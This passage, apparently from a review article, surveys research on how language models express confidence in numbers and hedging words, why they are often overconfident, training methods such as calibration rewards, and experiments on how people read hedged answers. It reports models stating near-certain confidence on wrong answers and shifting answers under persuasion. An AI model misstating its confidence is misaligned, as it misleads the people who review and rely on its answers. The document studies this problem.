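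The extreme case is an even smaller model, Gemma 3 4B. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked it 1,000 quiz questions. It answered 57% of them correctly but stated near-maximum confidence 98% of the time. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.554), so sorting by it would do little to help a reviewer find the errors.

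The same model's internal signals were more informative. A measure of how widely it spread its probability across possible first tokens of the answer had an AUROC of 0.701, and a probe of its last layer reached 0.805. Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Confidence Alignment*, found a similar mismatch in three other small models, where the rank correlation between the stated percentage and the token probability of the chosen answer averaged between 0.19 and 0.34. When they trained each model to state its token probability, the correlation rose to 0.42 in one model and fell in the other two. In the model that improved, both measures were mostly above 90% before training, so the training may only have reinforced that pattern.

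Stated confidence can also become less well calibrated during a conversation. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models a question and then tried to persuade them to change their answer. They tested three models on three question sets. The expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence rose at the second turn in eight of the nine combinations.

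| Model | TriviaQA, first and second turn | SciQ, first and second turn | NQ, first and second turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22, 0.42 | 0.15, 0.32 | 0.42, 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.44, 0.58 | 0.20, 0.35 | 0.34, 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.26, 0.31 | 0.15, 0.20 | 0.48, 0.47 |

Llama 3.1 8B switched from right answers to wrong ones much more often than from wrong to right. After a reviewer argues with a model, its new percentage may therefore be a less reliable guide to whether its answer is right than the original was. The messages in the experiment were deliberately persuasive, though, and a neutral request to check the answer might have a different effect. The experiment measured calibration at each turn but did not test whether the new percentages were still higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

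### Why models guess and why their numbers run high

One proposed cause is the way developers grade models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 5% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.05 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing scores better on average however small the chance, so developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will tend to reward it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, including Humanity's Last Exam, give no credit for "I don't know".

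Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points, so a model that is exactly 75% sure has an expected score of zero if it answers, since $0.75 \times 1 - 0.25 \times 3 = 0$. (The paper prints a penalty of two for this threshold, but its formula gives three.) The paper uses the term "behavioural calibration" for answering only when confidence is above the threshold, whatever the threshold is. Researchers can test for this without asking the model for a percentage.

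The argument is a better explanation for why a model guesses than for why it attaches 95% to the guess. Accuracy grading ignores the percentage, so it neither rewards 95% over 40% nor penalises a wrong number. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this kind of reward, for correct answers only. Afterwards, the model answered 63% of the test questions correctly, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, the same as if it had stated 100% every time. But its ECE had been 0.53 before this training, so the reward can't be the original cause of its overconfidence. Human raters' preference for assertive text may contribute to overconfidence in models that learn from such ratings.

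A second line of work looks for the parts of the network that produce a model's stated confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) studied two models with about three billion parameters each. Each model answered a question and then, in a separate step, rated its confidence in that answer from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers made a second version of the conversation, changing only the answer to the correct one. They concentrated on cases where the model gave its own wrong answer a much higher rating than the correct one.

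Zhao and colleagues needed a measure of confidence that they could trace back through the network. Before a model produces a token, it computes a score for every possible token. The researchers took the average score for a set of high numbers, from 70 to 99, and subtracted the average for a set of low numbers, from 0 to 30. They then estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to this difference. The largest contributions came mainly from a small group of components in the middle and later layers, and much the same group appeared on three question sets. When the researchers cut the 3,000 most important of more than 500,000 connections, the difference shrank by 74% to 79%.

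Adjusting these components while the model rated its answers greatly improved calibration. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the Llama model tested started with an ECE of 0.570 and a Brier score of 0.495. Replacing the components' activity with a fixed average lowered these to 0.018 and 0.161. A gentler adjustment gave a higher ECE (0.063) but a lower Brier score (0.146). The fixed average probably made the model's stated confidence more similar from answer to answer, leaving it well calibrated but less able to separate right answers from wrong ones, like the constant model in the ten-answer example.

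Cacioli describes two further studies from 2026. Kumaran and colleagues found that models compute a confidence while they write the answer, store it near the answer and retrieve it when they have to state a number. Miao and Ungar found that the internal signal for being right and the signal for the stated number point in unrelated directions. If both findings hold for larger models, a model that states high confidence in a wrong answer may still contain a sign of the error, but fail to use it when producing the number.

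### Training with a reward for honest numbers

Damani and colleagues tried to correct the missing incentive directly. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model reason about a question, give an answer, analyse its uncertainty and state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is one point for a right answer, minus the squared error of the confidence:

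$$R = \text{correct} - (q - \text{correct})^2,$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% earns 0.99 and a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81. A wrong answer at 10% loses only 0.01.

One might worry that the model would learn to give answers that are certainly wrong and state 0%, since those have no squared error. The expected reward shows why it should not. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, then

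$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \big[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The model does best by stating $q = p$. It then earns $p^2$ on average, which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. An answer with an even chance of being right earns 0.25 on average, while a deliberate mistake earns 0. Without the point for correctness, the deliberate mistake would earn the maximum. It would also beat the even-chance answer if the penalty were logarithmic instead of squared, because that answer, stated with 50% confidence, would earn about −0.19 on average.

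The main experiment used HotpotQA, whose questions require a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so that the model often had to answer without enough evidence. After training, they also tested it on six other question sets.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on six other sets | ECE | AUROC |
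|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| same, with a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR almost eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE) and lowered accuracy by about one point. Most of the improvement in calibration came from RLCR's reward. Prompting a model trained with the ordinary reward to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

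Discrimination improved less, to an AUROC of 0.69. The token probabilities of the model trained with the ordinary reward had a slightly higher AUROC on HotpotQA, 0.72, but were badly calibrated. On the other question sets, RLCR's ECE was 0.21, seven times as high as on HotpotQA. The RLCR model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

Wang and colleagues found a further limit when they applied RLCR to Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model whose confidence was already bunched at high values. The model's ECE fell during training, but its AUROC did not rise. On the harder of two sets of mathematics problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

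Their explanation is that reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces. They prove, for a simplified model, that training pushes the model towards or away from a given number in proportion to how often the model states it. If a model almost never states 30%, training has almost no chance to reinforce that answer, even when it would have earned more reward. The model can still lower its calibration error by moving from one common high value to another, without learning which answers deserve low confidence.

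Wang and colleagues therefore add a stage of ordinary fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a confidence target halfway between the share of the 50 that are right and its own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The training set contains equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that low confidence is no longer rare. The model learns the confidence target from every response but learns the reasoning only from those that are right. Across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement-learning methods, this stage improved calibration and discrimination, while accuracy stayed similar.

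Cacioli's attempt to retrain Gemma 3 4B also suggests that training needs examples of low confidence. He sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that were right as the target. His registered plan kept only questions on which the model's most common answer was right, so nearly all the targets were high, and AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. When he included all the questions, it rose to 0.774 on new ones. This second run was not part of the plan and needs replication. The retrained model almost always stated 5% or 95% confidence. It was right on 22% of the answers it gave 5% and 77% of those it gave 95%, so its stated confidence was useful for choosing which answers to check but not accurate as a probability. Its accuracy on the questions also fell by 7.5 percentage points.

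### From quiz questions to reports, code and case notes

A model's stated confidence on a quiz question refers to one short answer, but a report contains many claims. If each of 20 claims has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole report is free of error is 36%. A single percentage for the report could be accurate and still not show a reviewer which claims to check.

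The model can instead state a confidence for each claim. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people, with a percentage confidence for each claim, and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The articles supported 83 of the 100 claims, contradicted five, and did not settle the other 12. An AI judge had initially marked 20 claims as contradicted, but the researchers overturned 15 of those verdicts by hand. Average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted ones, though the model gave one of the five contradicted claims a confidence of at least 90%. The AUROC was 0.884, but five errors are far too few for a firm estimate.

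Good calibration on one set of questions is also weak evidence of good calibration on harder ones. A model whose confidence hardly falls when its accuracy does, such as Qwen3-8B, can be well calibrated on a benchmark and overconfident in a specialist's daily work. ConfidenceBench uses questions its author chose to expose particular failures, so its error rates do not predict those in ordinary use and may be higher.

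Coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench count a change as right if it passes a set of tests. A well-calibrated 90% would then mean a 90% chance of passing those tests, but a reviewer also needs to know whether the change is secure and does what the customer asked for. Case notes can also be wrong because of what they leave out. If a model summarises a patient's history and omits an allergy, every sentence may be true and deserve its high percentage, and the doctor could not tell from those percentages that anything was missing.

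## Language studies: what models' hedging words mean and how readers take them

Most people who use a chatbot never ask it for a percentage, so they can judge its confidence only from its wording. A hedge can mislead them in two ways. The model may use a hedge that doesn't match its internal confidence, such as "very likely" for an answer that only half of its repeated samples agree with. The reader may also interpret the hedge as a different probability than most people would.

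### Scoring a sentence against internal confidence

Researchers call a hedge faithful if it matches the model's internal confidence, whether or not the answer is true. Calibration, by contrast, compares confidence with correctness, as *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) points out. The usual score comes from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024). Researchers put the same question to the model several times and count the share of answers that do not contradict the claim. This share is the internal confidence, $C$. A second language model then rates the sentence's decisiveness, $D$, which is the probability a reader would give the claim from its wording alone. For a response with $n$ claims, faithfulness is

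$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |D_i - C_i|.$$

Suppose a model writes "Bruce Beresford directed *Two of Us*", and only three of ten further answers are compatible with that claim. The model's internal confidence in the claim is 0.3 and the sentence's decisiveness is about 1, so the sentence scores 0.3. "It is unlikely that Bruce Beresford directed *Two of Us*" has a decisiveness of about 0.25 and would score 0.95.

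To score a model on a whole question set, researchers sort its responses into ten bins by internal confidence, average the scores within each bin, and then average the ten results. The final average, called cMFG (conditional mean faithful generation), gives the rare low-confidence answers as much weight as the common high-confidence ones. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) and *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) both describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose decisiveness is unrelated to its confidence. A model that never hedges does score 0.5, but some other strategies that ignore confidence score higher. The table is derived from the formula and assumes that responses fill all the bins.

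| Wording strategy | cMFG |
|---|---|
| never hedges | 0.50 |
| picks a level of decisiveness at random | 0.67 |
| calls every answer "possible" (decisiveness 0.5) | 0.75 |
| matches decisiveness to confidence exactly | 1.00 |

A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 may therefore mean only that a model hedges more, without hedging the claims it is least sure of.

### What models do by default and when told to hedge

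None of the models in the 2024 study hedged without special instructions, even when their repeated answers disagreed, so all scored close to 0.5. When asked to hedge, the models hedged some claims they repeated consistently and stated others flatly even though their samples conflicted. *MetaFaith* (2025) also found scores near or below 0.5 without instructions. Asking for uncertainty raised scores by up to 0.2, but no prompt worked best for every model. By May 2026, according to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, leading models typically scored between 0.5 and 0.7, which is still less than a model would score by calling everything "possible".

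Models' hedging also depends on the social situation. Ulmer and colleagues gave six commercial models the same 250 quiz questions and told them to answer as, for example, an employee trying to impress a boss or a citizen addressing a monarch. In strict hierarchies the models almost always expressed uncertainty, often with both words and numbers, while in a neutral setting most used one or neither. How well their hedges matched their errors varied widely between settings. Since the questions stayed the same, at least part of the hedging came from the role the model was playing.

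A reviewer cares less about faithfulness than about whether hedged answers are more often wrong. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. They trained a small model on human ratings of thousands of hedged sentences to score the wording of each answer, then measured how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the AUROC for hedges, with and without an instruction to hedge when unsure, and for stated percentages.

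| Model | Hedges, no instruction | Hedges, told to hedge | Percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

GPT-5's percentages helped predict its errors, but its hedges barely did. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the opposite pattern once it had the instruction. A developer therefore can't judge a model's hedges from a benchmark of its percentages. The figures for hedges may also somewhat overstate their value to a reviewer, because Tao and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as zero confidence, and a reviewer can spot a refusal without help.

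### Reasoning models sound less sure without being less sure

Reasoning models often write phrases such as "wait, let me check that" in their working, which are natural to read as signs of doubt. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) examined whether the doubt in the wording matches the model's internal confidence at each step in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*.

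Repeated sampling is awkward here because a second attempt at the same problem may take quite different steps. Gani and colleagues therefore kept the reasoning up to a given step, sampled ten continuations from that point, and counted how many were consistent with the original step. They used two other estimates, one based on token probabilities and one that also uses the model's hidden states.

Their most informative comparison is between two ordinary models and versions of the same models fine-tuned on long reasoning traces. These are the averages on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions.

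| Model | Decisiveness | Confidence from hidden states | Confidence from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| same, after reasoning training | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| same, after reasoning training | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

Decisiveness fell steeply in both models. Internal confidence rose slightly in Llama. In Qwen it fell on only one of the two measures, and by much less than decisiveness. The models had learned a hesitant style of working from the training. Prompts that improve the hedges of ordinary models made almost no difference to the faithfulness of reasoning models.

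The size of the mismatch is harder to establish. The token-probability estimate is an average of log probabilities divided by eight, so a value of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance, and a different divisor would change the gap between the estimate and decisiveness. The three estimates also differed for the same text. Across individual steps, the rank correlation with decisiveness was 0.45 for token probabilities, 0.21 for hidden states and 0.16 for repeated sampling.

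These results concern only the model's reasoning. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, letting GPT-5 reason for longer made the hedges in its final answers a better guide to correctness. A reviewer who can see both the reasoning and the answer may do better to attend to the hedges in the answer and ignore hesitations in the reasoning.

### Assertive wording and "internal certainty"

Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, studied explanations instead of short answers. GPT-4 judged whether political statements were true or false, explained each verdict and gave an uncertainty score, which the researchers rescaled to fit its actual accuracy. They call the result "internal certainty", but it is adjusted verbalised confidence, not a token probability. To measure assertiveness, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on texts rated by human coders. They also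 asked 467 Americans to each rate four explanations from 0 to 10.

The model's assertiveness scores correlated 0.55 with people's ratings but only 0.064 with internal certainty (a table in the same paper gives 0.593 and 0.054). So an automatic score can roughly capture how assertive a text sounds to readers, which is almost unrelated to how sure the model claims to be.

The second figure probably exaggerates the problem, though. For the survey, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each explanation in a more assertive and a less assertive version. This changed the wording but not the certainty score, so the survey's design pushed the correlation towards zero. In the paper's main comparison, which did not include the rewritten versions, the correlation was 0.3, which is still weak and fits the evidence from short answers. Ghafouri and colleagues also acknowledge that a correlation cannot be used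 to tell whether the explanations were too assertive overall.

### Putting a known probability into words

A model might hedge badly because its wording doesn't reflect its internal confidence, or because it matches words to the wrong probabilities. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) isolated the second possibility by supplying the probabilities. Each prompt contained 100 estimates, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, supposedly from a system that predicts floods, cancer or some other event. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for the event's likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was.

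The researchers scored nine models from 0 to 1 on whether stronger phrases went with higher numbers, and lowered the score for phrases a model never used. On likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, Qwen3-32B 0.78 and the small DeepSeek-R1-7B 0.18. GPT-5.4's choices differed from published numerical meanings for the same phrases by eight percentage points on average. Most of the other models were off by 24 to 41 points and tended to overstate the likelihood.

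No model scored above 0.40 on the certainty of the prediction. They all used only a few moderate phrases, such as "somewhat certain", even when the prompt stated the relevant figures. This part of the test may be too harsh. Even the most scattered sets of estimates had a standard deviation of only about seven percentage points, so a sensible writer might not need all seven phrases. When the researchers scored the answers against the variance of the estimates instead, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57.

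GPT-5.4, at least, can choose a suitable phrase for a likelihood when given the number. If similarly capable models still hedge poorly about their own answers, vocabulary is unlikely to be the reason. It is more plausible that their internal confidence has too little influence on their choice of words, though the experiment did not test this.

### Faithful uncertainty tuning

Eikema and colleagues tried to train models to hedge in line with their internal confidence. Their method, faithful uncertainty tuning, has the model answer each training question ten times and uses how far each answer agrees with the rest as the measure of confidence. It then adds a hedge to each answer using a fixed scale, based on an analysis of many studies of how people interpret such words. An answer with a confidence between 40% and 55% becomes "possible", one between 55% and 70% "likely", and one above 90% "certain".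 The researchers then fine-tune the model on its own hedged answers. The procedure needs no answer key because it doesn't measure whether answers are correct.

They tried two styles of hedge, one that a second model added within the sentence and one that they added after it as a separate remark, such as "It is likely." The table gives cMFG scores on PopQA.

| Model | Plain prompt | Told to hedge | Trained, hedge woven in | Trained, hedge appended |
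|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

For OLMo 2 13B, the gains carried over to two other question sets, and accuracy fell by between 0.5 and 3.6 percentage points.

A model would score close to this, 0.75, by attaching "possible" to every answer, so these scores don't prove that the hedges follow internal confidence. The paper's examples are more encouraging. The trained model called it "very likely" that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else* and "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley directed *Two of Us*. Tao and colleagues provide firmer evidence from applying a similar method to Qwen3-8B. The AUROC of the model's hedges rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on one question set and from 0.48 to 0.58 on SimpleQA, and uniform hedging could not have produced either gain.

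A different approach edits the model's output without changing the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a system that rewrites a finished answer so that its wording matches a confidence estimate. The estimate can come from token probabilities, repeated samples or the original wording. The paper reports large improvements in calibration and faithfulness.

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its internal confidence is high and the faithful word is "certain". DeepSeek Flash repeated several of its TriviaQA mistakes this way. Faithful hedges can therefore help reviewers spot answers that vary between attempts, but not mistakes the model repeats consistently, and better training in faithful hedging will not change this.

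An answer that begins "It is unlikely that" is also odd, because it presents the model's best guess as probably false. A plain "I don't know" might be just as useful to a reviewer.

### What people hear in "possible" and "very likely"

Doubts about how readers interpret hedging words are much older than language models. In 1951, an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ran from 20% to 80%. In a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, he proposed giving such words fixed meanings, with "probable" meaning about 75%.

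The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) adopted a scale of the same kind, on which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. David Budescu and colleagues showed members of the public sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probabilities the authors meant. People's estimates were closer to 50% than the official definitions, even when they could consult those definitions. An organisation can therefore control how its writers use a word more easily than how readers interpret it.

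According to research that Ulmer and colleagues review, people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The teacher checking quiz answers should check any answer with more than a 6% chance of being wrong and rewrite any with more than a 75% chance. If she takes "possibly velocity" to mean an 89% chance that the answer is right, she should check it, but if she takes it to mean 17%, she should write her own. A difference in interpretation matters only when it moves her across one of these thresholds.

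People take the same hedging phrase to mean a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one. They also give a higher probability to "possible" deafness than to "possible" insomnia, even when the two conditions are equally common. One explanation is that people know speakers soften bad news out of politeness, and correct for it. These studies concerned human speakers, but if readers make the same correction for a model, they may overestimate the chance of serious errors.

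### People and models reading the same phrases

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, gave people and models the same task. In a typical item, they read that a named woman believed it was "likely" that her boss had two pets, and were asked how probable she thought it was. They could not know whether the statement was true, so they had to judge from the word "likely". Ninety-four people rated 14 such phrases in steps of five percentage points.

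As a group, people ranked the phrases in a consistent order, but individuals often disagreed about the number each phrase meant. Two ratings of the same phrase matched only about 18% of the time, and the most common number for each phrase received an average of just 28% of the ratings. Seven of the ten models matched the group better than a typical person did, because they tended to give the most common human answers. A model may therefore use "likely" in the standard sense and still mislead many readers who understand the word differently.

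A single score for a hedged sentence can hide a lot of disagreement among raters. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings of hedged sentences and discarded those outside a range set by their most reliable raters, which left fewer than 13,000. Some of the discarded ratings came from careless workers, but the researchers say that both 30% and 70% would be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

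Belem and colleagues then replaced the statements about pets and flights with checkable ones, half true and half false. The task was still to judge what the speaker believed, so whether a statement was true should not have affected the answers. People's answers hardly changed, but the models' own estimates of whether a statement was true influenced theirs. The six best models gave numbers seven points lower on average when the statement was false, and the gap reached 49.5 points for the word "possible".

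A model can distort hedges when it summarises someone else's work. Asked for a headline about scientists who thought it "probable" that humans are the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that they "conclude" it. When the same word described a supposed link between vaccines and autism, ChatGPT wrote "possible link". Both changes moved the text towards the scientific consensus, but neither headline reported the confidence stated in the passage. A reviewer who checks only the summary would not know that the hedge had changed.

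The same weakness could affect the faithfulness studies, most of which use a language model to rate decisiveness. If the rating model treats a claim as false, it may rate the sentence as less decisive than a person would. Eikema and colleagues compared their rating model with 100 human labels and found a rank correlation of 0.92, and Gani and colleagues report 0.87 for short texts. These figures are reassuring, but neither check compared true claims with false ones.

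### Fluent prose as a sign of knowledge

Many model errors contain no hedge, so readers can judge the text only by the quality of its prose. Ulmer and colleagues describe a test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from excerpts. It was wrong 67% of the time, hedged 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

Readers who judge a language model's prose as they would a person's may overestimate how much the model knows. Trusting clear, precise writing about drug interactions is reasonable when a person wrote it, because that person has usually studied the subject and would lose credibility if the claims proved false. A language model can produce the same prose whether or not its answer is right, and it is not embarrassed by errors.

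Parts of this argument have experimental support. The survey by Ghafouri and colleagues shows that people notice differences in assertiveness, but it did not test whether assertive explanations changed what anyone believed. Studies of human speakers, reviewed by Ulmer and colleagues, found that confident speakers are more persuasive at first but lose more credibility than speakers who hedged when listeners learn that they were wrong. Ulmer and colleagues also suggest that a chatbot's cooperative tone makes people less watchful, but this is a conjecture.

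Developers ask their models to express doubt. OpenAI's first Model Spec, a May 2024 description of how its models should behave, ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about how confident it is.

Training can work against these aims. Developers often use a reward model, a network trained on human preferences, to score a language model's responses during training. Ulmer and colleagues cite an analysis by Zhou and others in which reward models scored plain statements favourably and hedged ones negatively. OpenAI's ranking places a hedged answer above a plain one if the answer is wrong, and below it if the answer is right. Training with a reward model that marks down every hedge therefore discourages hedging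 even on wrong answers, where it is useful.

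## Experiments with members of the public reading hedged answers

Training that discourages hedges matters to reviewers only if hedges change what readers believe or do. Some experiments with members of the public test belief by asking people to estimate how likely an answer is to be right, and others test behavior by having them decide whether to adopt it. Most participants are online workers who answer quiz questions for a few dollars and know little about the subject.

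### How hedges and length change belief

Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with a model's answer to each question and its explanation. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct, without seeing the model's internal confidence. Some saw four-option exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or by PaLM 2, a Google model. Others saw trivia questions with short answers from GPT-4o mini.

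In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models wrote by default. For the second, with the other 179 people, the researchers had the models write explanations in nine styles, combining three levels of confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") with three lengths. Each person saw a question once, in one style, and the researchers spread the styles evenly over the questions, so readers could not tell from a hedge whether the answer was right.

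For all three models, people still gave the lowest probabilities to "not sure" answers, higher ones to "somewhat sure" answers, and the highest to "sure" answers.

People also rated answers with long explanations most likely to be correct and answers with only a hedge least likely. A typical long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, a typical short one had 24 to 34, and an answer with only a hedge had about nine. But the long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of their estimates was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a hedge, and the statistical analysis found moderate evidence of no difference.

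Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue. Most participants lacked the knowledge to test the reasoning, so they may have had few other cues to use. A physics teacher might get more from a long explanation of the colliding carts. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly judged GPT-3.5's answers about as well as the others did (AUROC 0.600 and 0.579), but a self-rating is a poor measure of expertise.

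The hedged explanations sometimes differed from the confident ones in more than tone. The researchers produced them by asking the model to explain why it was not sure. One short explanation for the question about the carts opened with doubt that the answer was velocity and ended with the statement that linear momentum was correct. A reader had good reason to doubt the answer even without the hedge. A third experiment, with 81 more people, reduced this problem by having the models rewrite their default explanations in a more confident or less confident tone, and gave similar results.

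### Matching hedges to internal confidence

Steyvers and colleagues used the ratings they already had to estimate whether hedges would help people judge answers if they matched the model's internal confidence. They chose two confidence thresholds for each model. For GPT-3.5, the rule assigned "not sure" to answers with an internal confidence of up to 65%, "somewhat sure" to those between 65% and 75%, and "sure" to anything higher. They then kept a rating only if the participant happened to have seen the hedge the rule assigned, which left roughly a third of the ratings.

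| Model | ECE, internal confidence | ECE, people with default explanations | ECE, people with matched hedges | AUROC, internal confidence | AUROC, people with default explanations | AUROC, people with matched hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

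The paper defines the calibration gap as the difference in ECE between people's estimates and the model's internal confidence, and the discrimination gap as the same difference in AUROC. For GPT-3.5, matching reduced the calibration gap from 0.160 to 0.046 and the discrimination gap from 0.162 to 0.057. For PaLM 2, it reduced the calibration gap by about half and the discrimination gap by about a third. For GPT-4o mini, people's estimates ended up better calibrated than the model's internal confidence, which tended to be too low.

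No participant saw a set of answers whose hedges all matched the model's internal confidence. The answers were hedged at random, and the improvement comes from selecting the ratings where the hedge happened to match. The other results made this improvement almost certain, because "not sure" lowered people's ratings and answers with low internal confidence were more often wrong. The selected ratings therefore included low ratings for answers that were often wrong. People who saw only matched hedges might learn to rely on them more, or might stop noticing them.

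The researchers also chose the thresholds that gave the best results on these same ratings. When they averaged over all possible thresholds for GPT-3.5, people's ECE was 0.203 and their AUROC was 0.649. Both are still better than with the default explanations, but only a little over half of the improvement remains.

The choice of questions probably made people look more overconfident than they would be in ordinary use, at least for one model. To get an even spread of internal confidence, the researchers included many questions that the models often got wrong. GPT-4o mini was right on 63% of the questions in the experiment, but on 85% of a larger sample of trivia. A person whose confidence in its answers averaged 85% would be overconfident in the experiment but about right on the larger sample. The choice of questions does not explain people's overconfidence in PaLM 2, which was right about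 half the time on both the selected questions and the full exam set.

### Doubting an answer without being able to correct it

The researchers' university, UC Irvine (2025), announced that adding uncertainty phrasing "can help users better gauge accuracy". The ratings support this, but better ratings did not lead to better answers. Participants who saw exam questions also chose their own answer after reading the model's. Those who read GPT-3.5's answers were right 51% of the time, compared with 52% for the model, and those who read PaLM 2's were right 45% of the time, compared with 47%.

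Participants kept the model's answer in 82% of cases. The answers they overrode were right only 39% of the time, so they had some idea of which ones to doubt, but their replacements were right 33% of the time. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at the cases with matched hedges, people's answers were no more accurate.

A reader who correctly doubts one of four options must still find the right one among the other three, so a hedge can help her reject an answer without helping her correct it. Her better sense of which answers were wrong might have been useful if she could have looked up the right ones or passed the doubtful questions to someone who knew more.

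### Medical questions and an AI that was wrong half the time

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 online workers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers, with links to sources, attributed to a fictional "AI system A". The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, an AI search service, in July 2023. The researchers chose the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong.

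The first group saw the answers without hedges. In the second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like" in place of a plain "Yes" or "No". In the third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The fourth group had no AI. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges, like those in the Steyvers experiments, contained no information about correctness.

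| | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 104 | 92 | 94 | 114 |
| Agreement with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Participants' accuracy | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
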